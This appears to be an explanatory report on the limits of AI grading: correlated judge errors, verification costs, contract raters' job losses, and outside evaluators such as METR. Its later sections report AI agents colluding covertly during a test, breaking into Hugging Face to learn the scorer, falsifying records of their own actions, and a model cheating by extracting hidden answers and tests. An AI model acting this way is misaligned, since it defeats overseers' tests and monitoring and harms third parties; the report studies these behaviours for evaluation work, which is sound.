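| Number of graders | Failures missed if errors are independent | Failures missed at a correlation of 0.6 | Cost per extra failure found at 0.6 |
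|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | $22 |
| 2 | 10 | 64 | $560 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 | $1,390 |
| 4 | Almost none | 41 | $2,460 |
| 5 | Almost none | 36 | $3,750 |

A different kind of check can be much less accurate than another grader and still be better value. Two graders together miss 64 failures, and a third would find about 14 of them. A check that misses 30% of failures, independently of the graders, would find about 45, making it the better buy at up to three times the price. It might be a program that inspects which files an agent changed, or an expert who questions the model directly.

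The same arithmetic applies to choosing a second grader. An independent check that missed 64% of all failures would help as much as an AI grader that misses only 10% but whose misses have a correlation of 0.6 with the original grader's.

### How strongly models' errors are correlated

How useful a second grader is therefore depends on *r*. Kim and colleagues studied 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

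More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models. Better graders may therefore not solve the problem, since they may make fewer mistakes but share more of them with other models.

Studies from 2026 measured the errors that models make as judges. They convert the average correlation into a number of effective votes, which is how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information as *n* correlated ones:

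**effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label was treated as correct. The judges' average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above about 2.6.

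Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of these items were ambiguous, so an "error" may be a defensible minority view. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

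Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The joint-miss formula gives a similar figure, about 7.4 times, for an error rate of 8%.

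*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops. The next table compares these results.

| Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
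| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

These correlations cover every kind of error, but the joint-miss formula requires the correlation between misses on real failures. A developer would have to measure that correlation on its own material, for instance by planting failures. Still, the *r* of 0.6 in the example is close to what the three strongest models showed.

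Own-family bias is only part of the problem, because choosing a grader from another family doesn't reliably lower the correlation. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 for judges from the same family and 0.34 for judges from different families. Kohli's study found a much smaller difference, about 0.44 against 0.39, and its most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. Hossain and colleagues found no real difference between pairs of leading models from the same provider and pairs from different ones.

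Evaluators who ignore the correlation between judges' votes can draw the wrong conclusion from a comparison. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges vote on samples of 100 pairs of answers. When they treated the 1,000 votes in each sample as independent evidence, one set of answers looked significantly better in 79% of samples. When they treated each pair as a single observation, the share fell to 52%.

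### Mixed panels and human checks

Mixing strong and weak models adds more independence than mixing models from different companies. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of a leading model and a small open one had an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8.

But weak judges also make more mistakes. The mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the 400 pairs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own. On a separate set of safety questions, the leading models were much less accurate while the small ones did about as well as before, and the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. So the extra independence helps mainly when the strong models lose much of their accuracy advantage.

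The evidence on whether a panel beats its best member is also mixed. It did in *SynthAVE*, but in Kohli's main tests the panel matched the best judge once and did clearly worse twice. But Kohli needed human labels to know which judge was best, so a buyer without them may still be safer with a small panel. *RoPoLL* (2026) used a pool of 13 judges and found that the gains from adding judges began to level off at about three.

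A developer that mainly fears missed failures can require unanimous approval instead of a majority. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested this on 492 database queries written by six open models. They ran each query on ten databases to determine whether it was correct. Some single judges accepted more than 60% of the wrong queries. Panels of four or five that had to agree accepted far fewer, but they also rejected more of the correct ones, which people would then have to review. The choice of members also mattered. The strongest models judged their own queries fairly well, while the weaker CodeLlama 34B could hardly tell its own correct queries from its wrong ones.

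People share errors too, though apparently less than models do. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the nine models. This estimate assumes that the people were interchangeable, and it doesn't show whether people and models miss the same failures. If they do, human review will help less than the number of votes suggests.

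Human review also depends on which transcripts people see. In Treutlein and colleagues' sabotage test at Anthropic, Bowman identified models that the automated report had missed, but he mainly read transcripts that the AI judge had scored as worrying. If the judge had scored a sabotaging model's transcripts as harmless, he might never have opened them. Reading a random sample of the other transcripts would help catch common failures but, as in the Petri illustration, would seldom catch rare ones.

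A small set of human labels can at least show how serious the problem is. Hossain and colleagues tested methods of adjusting for shared errors that needed about 100 trusted labels. At $25 each, those labels would cost $2,500, far less than the $20,000 for another pass by an AI grader in the earlier example.

### The theory of verification cost

Catalini, Hui and Wu's theory, introduced in the first section, explains why companies might accept weak checks even when they know the checks are weak. Automation keeps getting cheaper while verification still takes human time, so AI can do a growing range of tasks that people can't afford to check.

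Catalini and colleagues divide work into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Marking answers against a key belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone. Inventing a realistic audit scenario probably still belongs in the Human Artisan Zone, because models have been poor at it but an expert can recognise a good scenario. Foreseeing a kind of harm nobody has yet observed may belong in the Pure Tacit Zone. Judging whether millions of agent transcripts contain subtle sabotage belongs in the Runaway Risk Zone, because AI can cheaply produce a verdict on each transcript and people can't check more than a few.

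The theory predicts that companies will use AI in this last zone anyway, because they keep the gains and others bear part of the losses. Suppose a human check costs $25 per output, one output in 1,000 contains a failure, and each failure does $100,000 of damage. A check that always finds the failure prevents an average of $100 of damage per output, so it is worth the $25. But if the company bears only a fifth of the damage, the check saves it an average of just $20, so the company does better by skipping it.

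Having AI check AI can make this worse by giving the company false confidence. In the earlier example with 1,000 failures, a company that assumes its two graders are independent expects to miss 10 but misses 64. If each missed failure costs $20,000, the company expects to lose $200,000 but loses about $1.3 million. A different kind of check that costs $500,000 and finds 70% of the remaining failures would save about $900,000, but the company would expect it to save only $140,000.

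### Testing the theory

The argument about false confidence assumes that graders' errors are correlated, and the 2026 studies support this for judges with similar abilities. That assumption is much weaker when a leading model is paired with a very different one, or with a program that tests the outcome directly. A company that measures the correlation between its graders' errors and plans for it also avoids most of the false confidence, but it still faces the temptation to let others bear the losses.

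The assumption that human verification stays expensive is harder to defend. In the Petri illustration, triage by an AI judge made a human-led review 97% cheaper but missed two of 20 failures. Catalini and colleagues themselves want companies to invest in tools that help people verify more. If those tools improve quickly enough, the gap they describe between automation and verification could stop widening.

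Triage, though, reduces only the work of confirming failures that the AI judge can detect. To find the others, people still have to read what the judge passed, and triage doesn't reduce that work. If developers come to rely on similar judges, the remaining failures will be the ones that most judges miss, so a second AI judge will seldom find them.

Anthropic's experience with code fits the theory so far. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the company's code. But a bottleneck can form even while each review gets faster, if the amount of code grows faster than review time falls. A better test would be to give reviewers the same planted failures with and without AI help, then compare how long they take and how many they miss. If AI help saved time without increasing misses, including on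 failures that AI graders overlook, that would be evidence against the theory's central assumption.

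## Contract raters who grade chatbots

The cost of human verification depends on whose judgement a company needs. Contract raters, who grade and correct chatbots' answers, may earn about $20 an hour, while a psychiatrist doing similar work can earn $350. In 2025, hundreds of the lower-paid raters and annotators who worked on Google's and xAI's chatbots lost their jobs, while companies that supply experts grew quickly. AI graders are one of several possible causes.

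### GlobalLogic's raters

Raters at the outsourcing company GlobalLogic worked on Google's Gemini chatbot and on AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. Its "super raters", many of whom had advanced degrees, checked answers for accuracy, sourcing and natural wording, and rewrote bad ones. Pavithran's *Google mass layoff* cites WIRED's report that more than 200 contractors lost this work in at least two rounds of layoffs, with little or no notice. AFP put the number at almost 250.

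Internal documents reportedly showed that GlobalLogic was developing automation for tasks the raters did, and raters feared that their work was training it. But this doesn't show that the automation worked, or that it graded the answers after the raters left. Andrew Lauzon, one of the dismissed raters, said the only reason he was given was a "ramp-down on the project".

The raters also disputed their pay. Ricardo Levario, a former teacher and one of the first super raters, said GlobalLogic paid direct hires $28 to $32 an hour, while raters hired through other firms got $18 to $22 for the same work. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported his account that GlobalLogic had introduced a new policy on workers' "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. He lost his job soon afterwards. In April, according to The Nation (2025), GlobalLogic workers published a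 letter demanding fairer pay and job security. Some contractors later complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labour law, that the company had retaliated against them for organising.

Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were the employers and were responsible for working conditions. That reply doesn't address whether AI took over the rating. In April 2026, the labour board rejected a similar argument about writers and design analysts at another Google contractor, Accenture Flex. It ruled that the two companies must bargain with the workers' union as joint employers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). Google told reporters it would appeal because it does not control those workers' employment terms, according to SHRM, a human-resources association. The ruling doesn't cover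 GlobalLogic's raters.

TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* reports that by July 2026 Google had still not confirmed that AI was behind any of its many job cuts. The article links the raters' dismissal to disputes over pay and conditions. Someone who works with the raters told The Nation that Google might use as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. If so, GlobalLogic dismissed only about 2% of them.

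### xAI's switch to specialists

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave a clearer explanation for its cuts. Its annotators, whom it calls AI tutors, sort and explain data used to train the Grok chatbot. In September 2025, it told staff by email that it would hire specialist tutors faster and no longer needed most of the generalists. At least 500 people lost their jobs, and membership of the annotators' Slack channel fell from 1,500 to just over 1,000, according to Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up*.

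The Decoder reported that just before the cuts, tutors had to take skills tests that would supposedly decide their future roles. xAI promised to pay those it dismissed until their contracts ended, or until 30 November at the latest. When reporters asked about the cuts, xAI pointed to a post saying it would expand its specialist team tenfold.

xAI did start hiring specialists. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) describes advertisements for portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts, and the company also looked for accountants, scientists and comedians. But in June 2026 it paused this hiring. Bhowmik (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*, relays Bloomberg's sources, who did not expect the pause to be permanent and said that the volume of applicants had overwhelmed the recruiters.

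A few days later, the team had hundreds of experts, according to an internal note reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). That could be more or fewer than the 500 generalists who left. xAI's email is good evidence that the company wanted different people, but not that AI graders had replaced the old ones.

### What experts earn

Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies doctors, lawyers and other professionals to AI developers, puts its average pay at $111 an hour. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report from September 2026, compares this with $31 for the average AI trainer, a figure Mercor compiled from job sites. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, an Emirati report from the same month, gives a slightly lower average for Mercor and lists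 some of the industry's highest offers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and an advocacy group, found a median of $15 an hour among 160 US data workers surveyed.

| Work | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US data workers, median | $15 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| GlobalLogic super raters | $18 to $32 | Levario, in Pavithran |
| Some general tasks, such as reviewing AI search results | About $50 | Al Bayan |
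| Lawyers at Mercor | $60 to $150 | Dagens PS |
| Doctors at Mercor | $110 to $250 | Dagens PS |
| Consultants and investment bankers at Surge AI | $300 to $500 | Al Bayan |

Advertised rates can be far above what people earn. Dagens PS cites a Finnish broadcaster's report on a company that promised Swedish-speaking annotators at least €26 an hour, but workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3. Unpaid waiting also reduces earnings. In the US survey, two thirds of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available.

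The companies that supply experts have grown very fast. Mercor passed $2 billion in annualised revenue in June 2026, four months after passing $1 billion. In November its chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed $3 billion and more than 100 customers, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Surge AI, which supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, has passed $1 billion in revenue and has hundreds of thousands of gig workers. Scale AI was worth about $29 billion when Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025.

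Much of this revenue goes to the workers. Inc. Russia relays a TechCrunch report that Micro1, a smaller competitor, had $500 million in gross annualised revenue but only $150 million to $200 million net. Mercor says it pays out more than $4 million a day. At $111 an hour, that buys about 36,000 hours of work a day, equivalent to roughly 6,300 people working 40 hours a week. Estimates of Mercor's network range from 30,000 people to more than 100,000, so most must work part-time or not at all.

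### Did demand move or fall?

These figures show that spending on experts rose, but not whether people did more work in total. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on generalists at $20 an hour, then replaces them with $30 million of expert work at Mercor's average rate of $111, about five and a half times as much per hour. Its spending triples, but the hours it buys fall from 500,000 to about 270,000.

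Revenue also covers more than grading, since experts write training examples as well as tests. Some of Mercor's growth comes from companies outside the AI industry that have begun to evaluate and train their own models. Foody says AI developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. Foody (2026) argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models improve. He has an obvious interest in saying so, though Mercor's sales support him so far.

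Demand for any one kind of expert can be short-lived. Al Bayan reports that projects in a specialty start to shrink once the model has learned the skill well enough. Carolina Pérez Sands, a speech and language consultant who worked with Mercor, said that within weeks the model had learned so much from her corrections that it relied on her less.

So demand has probably moved towards experts, at least in money. Whether total human hours fell is unknown, and so is how much AI graders had to do with the dismissals. One way to separate the possible causes is to ask what happened to the answers that the raters used to grade:

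- If AI replaced the raters, an AI grader now scores those answers.
- If GlobalLogic lost part of its contract, raters at another company probably score them.
- If the developer changed its training methods, it may no longer need anyone to score them.
- If GlobalLogic was punishing organisers, it would still need people to do the work and would probably hire replacements.

More than one of these could be true at once. Work can also move to a developer's own staff, whom counts of contractors don't include. Bansal (2026) reports in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* that Meta employees who had to join an AI team say the job involves labelling data. Google could settle much of the question for its own products by publishing how many answers people and AI graders each scored before and after the dismissals.

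The suppliers are automating some of their own work too. Micro1's profit margins are rising as it generates more data automatically, such as machine-written descriptions of videos. It can sell the same data to several customers, at a gross margin of 80% to 90%. Foody says Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Micro1's case is fairly direct evidence that AI is replacing human data work, but that work is description rather than grading.

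### From rating answers to writing rubrics

Raters' work can make their jobs unnecessary. A developer can train an AI grader on some of their past ratings and calibrate it with others. A rubric written by an expert can replace even more rating, because an AI grader can apply it to any number of answers. At Mercor, experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answers.

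Suppose a doctor paid $111 an hour takes four hours to write a clinical case and its rubric. Over a year, the developer runs the case 20 times on each of 50 versions of its model, producing 1,000 answers. At 15 minutes per answer, the doctor would need 250 hours to grade them all, which would cost $27,750. If an AI grader applies the rubric and flags only 5% of the answers as doubtful for the doctor to review, the doctor spends four hours writing and 12.5 hours reviewing, which costs about $1,830.

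The doctor's work falls by 93%, or by 78% if the doubtful answers take an hour each instead of 15 minutes. The developer also needs a calibration set, but most of the routine grading disappears. Generalists lose the most, because most of their work is routine grading. But a company that needs a new clinical case still has to find a doctor.

Experts also continue to get work because newer models can answer the hard questions they wrote for earlier ones. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, but the latest version of ChatGPT answers them in half an hour. If the doctor's case were useful for only five versions of the model instead of 50, the developer would need ten cases a year, and writing them would take 40 hours instead of four.

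Faster progress in AI models makes each expert-written question obsolete sooner, so developers need more questions. This may explain how demand for experts can grow while their individual projects end within weeks. But once the experts in a field can no longer write questions that models get wrong, much of that demand disappears.

Poor labels from raters can also lead a developer to replace them too early. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. More than half of those given estimated times for their tasks said the times were often too short to do the work accurately. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* cites research showing that when human labels are very uncertain, an automatic grader's correlation with them can look artificially high. So a developer that rushes its raters may overestimate how well an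 AI grader can replace them.

### Where future experts come from

Catalini and colleagues worry about losing the routine work that trains future verifiers, and their concern seems to apply to raters too. Reading thousands of a chatbot's answers teaches a rater how the chatbot tends to fail, and a newly hired banker lacks that experience.

There is little direct evidence that rating jobs produce experts. Levario came to lead a team of super raters, and xAI's skills tests could have moved some generalists into specialist roles. But AWU-CWA and TechEquity say data workers often see no opportunity to advance, and 36% of the workers they surveyed believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. Many of GlobalLogic's super raters already had advanced degrees, and Mercor's doctors and lawyers learned their professions elsewhere.

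The supply of future expert graders therefore probably depends less on rating jobs than on junior jobs in medicine, law and programming. Dagens PS cites a Tufts University index estimating that 9.3 million American jobs could disappear within two to five years and that 55% of programmers' jobs are at risk. That forecast covers whole occupations, so it is weak evidence of whether juniors are losing the practice they need. Better evidence would come from following junior professionals for several years and testing whether those who did less routine work became worse at finding planted errors in a model's answers.

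## The Hugging Face investigation and embedded evaluators

Expert judgement is also scarce when an AI system causes an incident, because a small team may have far more evidence than it can read. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a hacking test that each should have taken alone. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' records, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains the outsiders' methods.

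### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August and revised their drafts elsewhere.

They had over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours, or 65 working years, to read them all once. At $100 an hour, that would cost $13 million. Even reading just the 63,000 or so text messages, at 30 seconds each, would take 525 hours, more than the 216 hours that three people can work in six 12-hour days.

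So agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. The investigators ran twelve of these sweeps over the full set.
2. For each sweep, an analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, went back to some of the transcripts for context and wrote up its conclusions.
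3. The investigators read what they could of these write-ups and checked selected passages against the transcripts.

The investigators themselves read many of the messages and passages from many of the transcripts. The analysis agents had picked out most of those passages, but the investigators also read some chosen at random and some that OpenAI's researchers pointed out. They questioned nine of those researchers in some depth. The report doesn't give the share of the material that people read or how long they spent on it. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps.

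METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. At $100 an hour, the 216 hours on site would have cost less than $22,000, so the AI would have cost about 18 times as much as the people. AI graders usually cost little to run, but here the AI went through an enormous dataset many times. METR concluded that without AI, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

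### What the analysis agents missed

METR calls its analysis agents "often-unreliable". One left out a large amount of data when it drew an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects other errors remain, and thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them.

The sweeps could also miss behaviour that investigators had not specifically targeted. An early sweep for deception missed agents that had falsified the records of their own actions. After finding some examples in follow-up work, the investigators ran a new sweep for that behaviour and found it in at least 96 transcripts. The new sweep still missed the agent that had founded the message board.

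False alarms were easier to deal with when a sweep returned few cases. A sweep for agents that considered warning a human returned ten, few enough for people to read, and three to six of them were real. The figure of 700 attackers also came from a sweep, and three people could not have confirmed that many one by one.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also evaluating agents that ran on the same model, which made up about 5% of those in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it said the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, which shows how correlated errors can make a second opinion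 useless. METR didn't notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to the investigators, but wasn't confident that it would have detected a lie.

The most valuable check was a simple test of whether the investigators had all the relevant transcripts. By the second visit, they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took 100 random messages and had an analysis agent look for the transcript in which each originated. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent traced only three of them. OpenAI's more detailed search traced six, so the agent had missed half of the traceable messages, but both results showed that most of the activity was missing from the set. OpenAI then provided a much larger set. When the investigators repeated the check, the agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for almost all the rest.

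### What OpenAI controlled

The investigators couldn't query the unreleased model that ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. METR also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to ask for data and accept what OpenAI chose to provide. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the agreement didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including the root causes, could take weeks or months.

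OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. But an evaluator that refuses a company's money can still depend on the company's goodwill, because it needs to be invited back.

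### One model, three scores

Two months earlier, METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol itself and encountered a problem that faster reading would not have solved. A June post (METR, 2026) describes an attempt to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code into its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR's result depended on how it counted such attempts.

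| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

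A simplified example shows why cheaper grading doesn't settle how to count cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of one length, with 40 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 30 cheats. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts cheats as failures, 57% if it discards them and 70% if it counts them as successes. The model therefore reaches the 50% mark unless cheats count as failures. Running a million attempts would make each rate more precise but wouldn't bring the three closer together.

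How to score cheating depends on what the test is for, and someone has to decide that. A buyer who wants working software should probably count cheating as failure, since a program written to fool the tests is useless to them. A security team that wants to know what the model could do undetected has more reason to count it as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating makes sense only if the model, playing fair, would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others. That may not be true, because models may be more likely to cheat on tasks they can't solve.

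AI systems can help find the cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits AI review of GPT-5's reasoning with detecting many cases. But even a reviewer that correctly flags every cheat leaves the evaluator with three possible scores. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so people may have to revisit the test as well as the scoring rule.

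METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

More recent evidence suggests that AI systems are still poor at deciding what to test. In November 2026, METR published a new version of its time-horizon measurements that included tasks requiring more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's account, models designed new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff are a small and demanding group, but they are also the people who would use such evaluations.

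### More money, too few people

AI grading has become much cheaper since 2023, yet funding for outside evaluators has increased. CNBC reported in October 2026 that METR had announced about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August. METR's contributions in 2024 totaled $13.6 million, according to its tax filing.

These figures measure different things, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), for example, announced about $17 million in October 2024, more than METR received in that whole year. If the $71 million arrives over three years, that is about $24 million a year, or 1.7 times what METR received in 2024. METR's funding has clearly grown, and it may raise more in the meantime, but the growth is probably smaller than the headline comparison suggests.

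Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on work in fields such as law and finance, has grown from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million in August, according to CNBC. Inc. Russia reports that the company's revenue is eight times what it was in 2025. Revenue per employee has therefore roughly doubled, as one would expect if software does more of the testing, though higher prices could also explain it.

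Model developers pay Vals to test their models. Its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, compares this to a student paying to take the SAT, the American college-entrance exam. The comparison is a little generous, because Vals could depend heavily on one large developer's fees in a way that the SAT doesn't depend on any one student's.

METR can't easily turn its new money into evaluations. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Barnes has also written that finding excellent researchers and engineers is the main constraint on METR's work, and that soaring pay at AI companies makes recruitment harder. Cheap AI graders don't relieve this shortage if METR lacks the people to design tests and interpret the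 results.

Deep access brings security costs too. After someone stole one of its API keys (passwords that let software use a model), METR (2026) introduced security reviews for researchers who publish applications online and expanded its monitoring. In early May 2026 it also became the target of a sustained hacking campaign. An evaluator has to pay for this protection no matter how little each AI grade costs, and a small evaluator has fewer projects to spread the expense across.

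OpenAI has described an incident at Irregular, one of its outside testing partners, in which a misconfigured environment gave models access to the public internet during a test that should have been isolated. Such incidents strengthen the case for having evaluators work on the developer's premises, where the developer can also control what they see.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Faculty's staff will be able to observe training, talk to Anthropic's employees and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

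OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do.

| Evaluator | Developer | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture (Faculty) | Anthropic | Safeguards, and whether models behave in line with human values |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
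| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, in two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models during training, for debugging and alignment |

Depending on the evaluation, OpenAI will provide source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, and let evaluators talk to the staff responsible. This is much more access than METR had in August, when it couldn't query the main model.

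Much of the OpenAI work involves reviewing existing checks. Transluce will look for what OpenAI's evaluations miss, METR will examine the company's monitoring, and Apollo will test whether the company's safeguards would catch a deceptive model. The agreements are an early sign of human work shifting to reviewing the checks as developers automate their testing, though only a few small organisations are involved.

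### Disputes over payment and access

Anthropic pays Accenture directly and has argued that the work was too urgent to wait for a better arrangement. In the long term, it argued, pooled or government money should fund evaluators. It is also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, in which the nonprofits would use their own funds.

Accenture has another reason to keep Anthropic happy, since the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer they assess. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. Tom's Guide reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, which shows there is money for the work but gives Accenture more to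 lose if the relationship deteriorates.

Refusing payment avoids only some of these conflicts. METR said in one report that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies, and that some of the people involved had close personal relationships with company staff. An evaluator could avoid such ties by hiring outsiders, but few of them have the necessary expertise.

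OpenAI may pay assessors in money or subsidised computing, but payment never depends on the results, according to a summary of its general policy by the website Stan Ventures. An evaluator may still worry about losing its next contract if it writes a harsh report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power. Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator.

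Companies and evaluators also disagree about how much a company's right to review a report limits the report's value. METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol required approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and it says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, though it called the evaluation an excellent step forward.

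The most serious dispute concerns OpenAI's own employees. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three people for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed that account, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to working with them.

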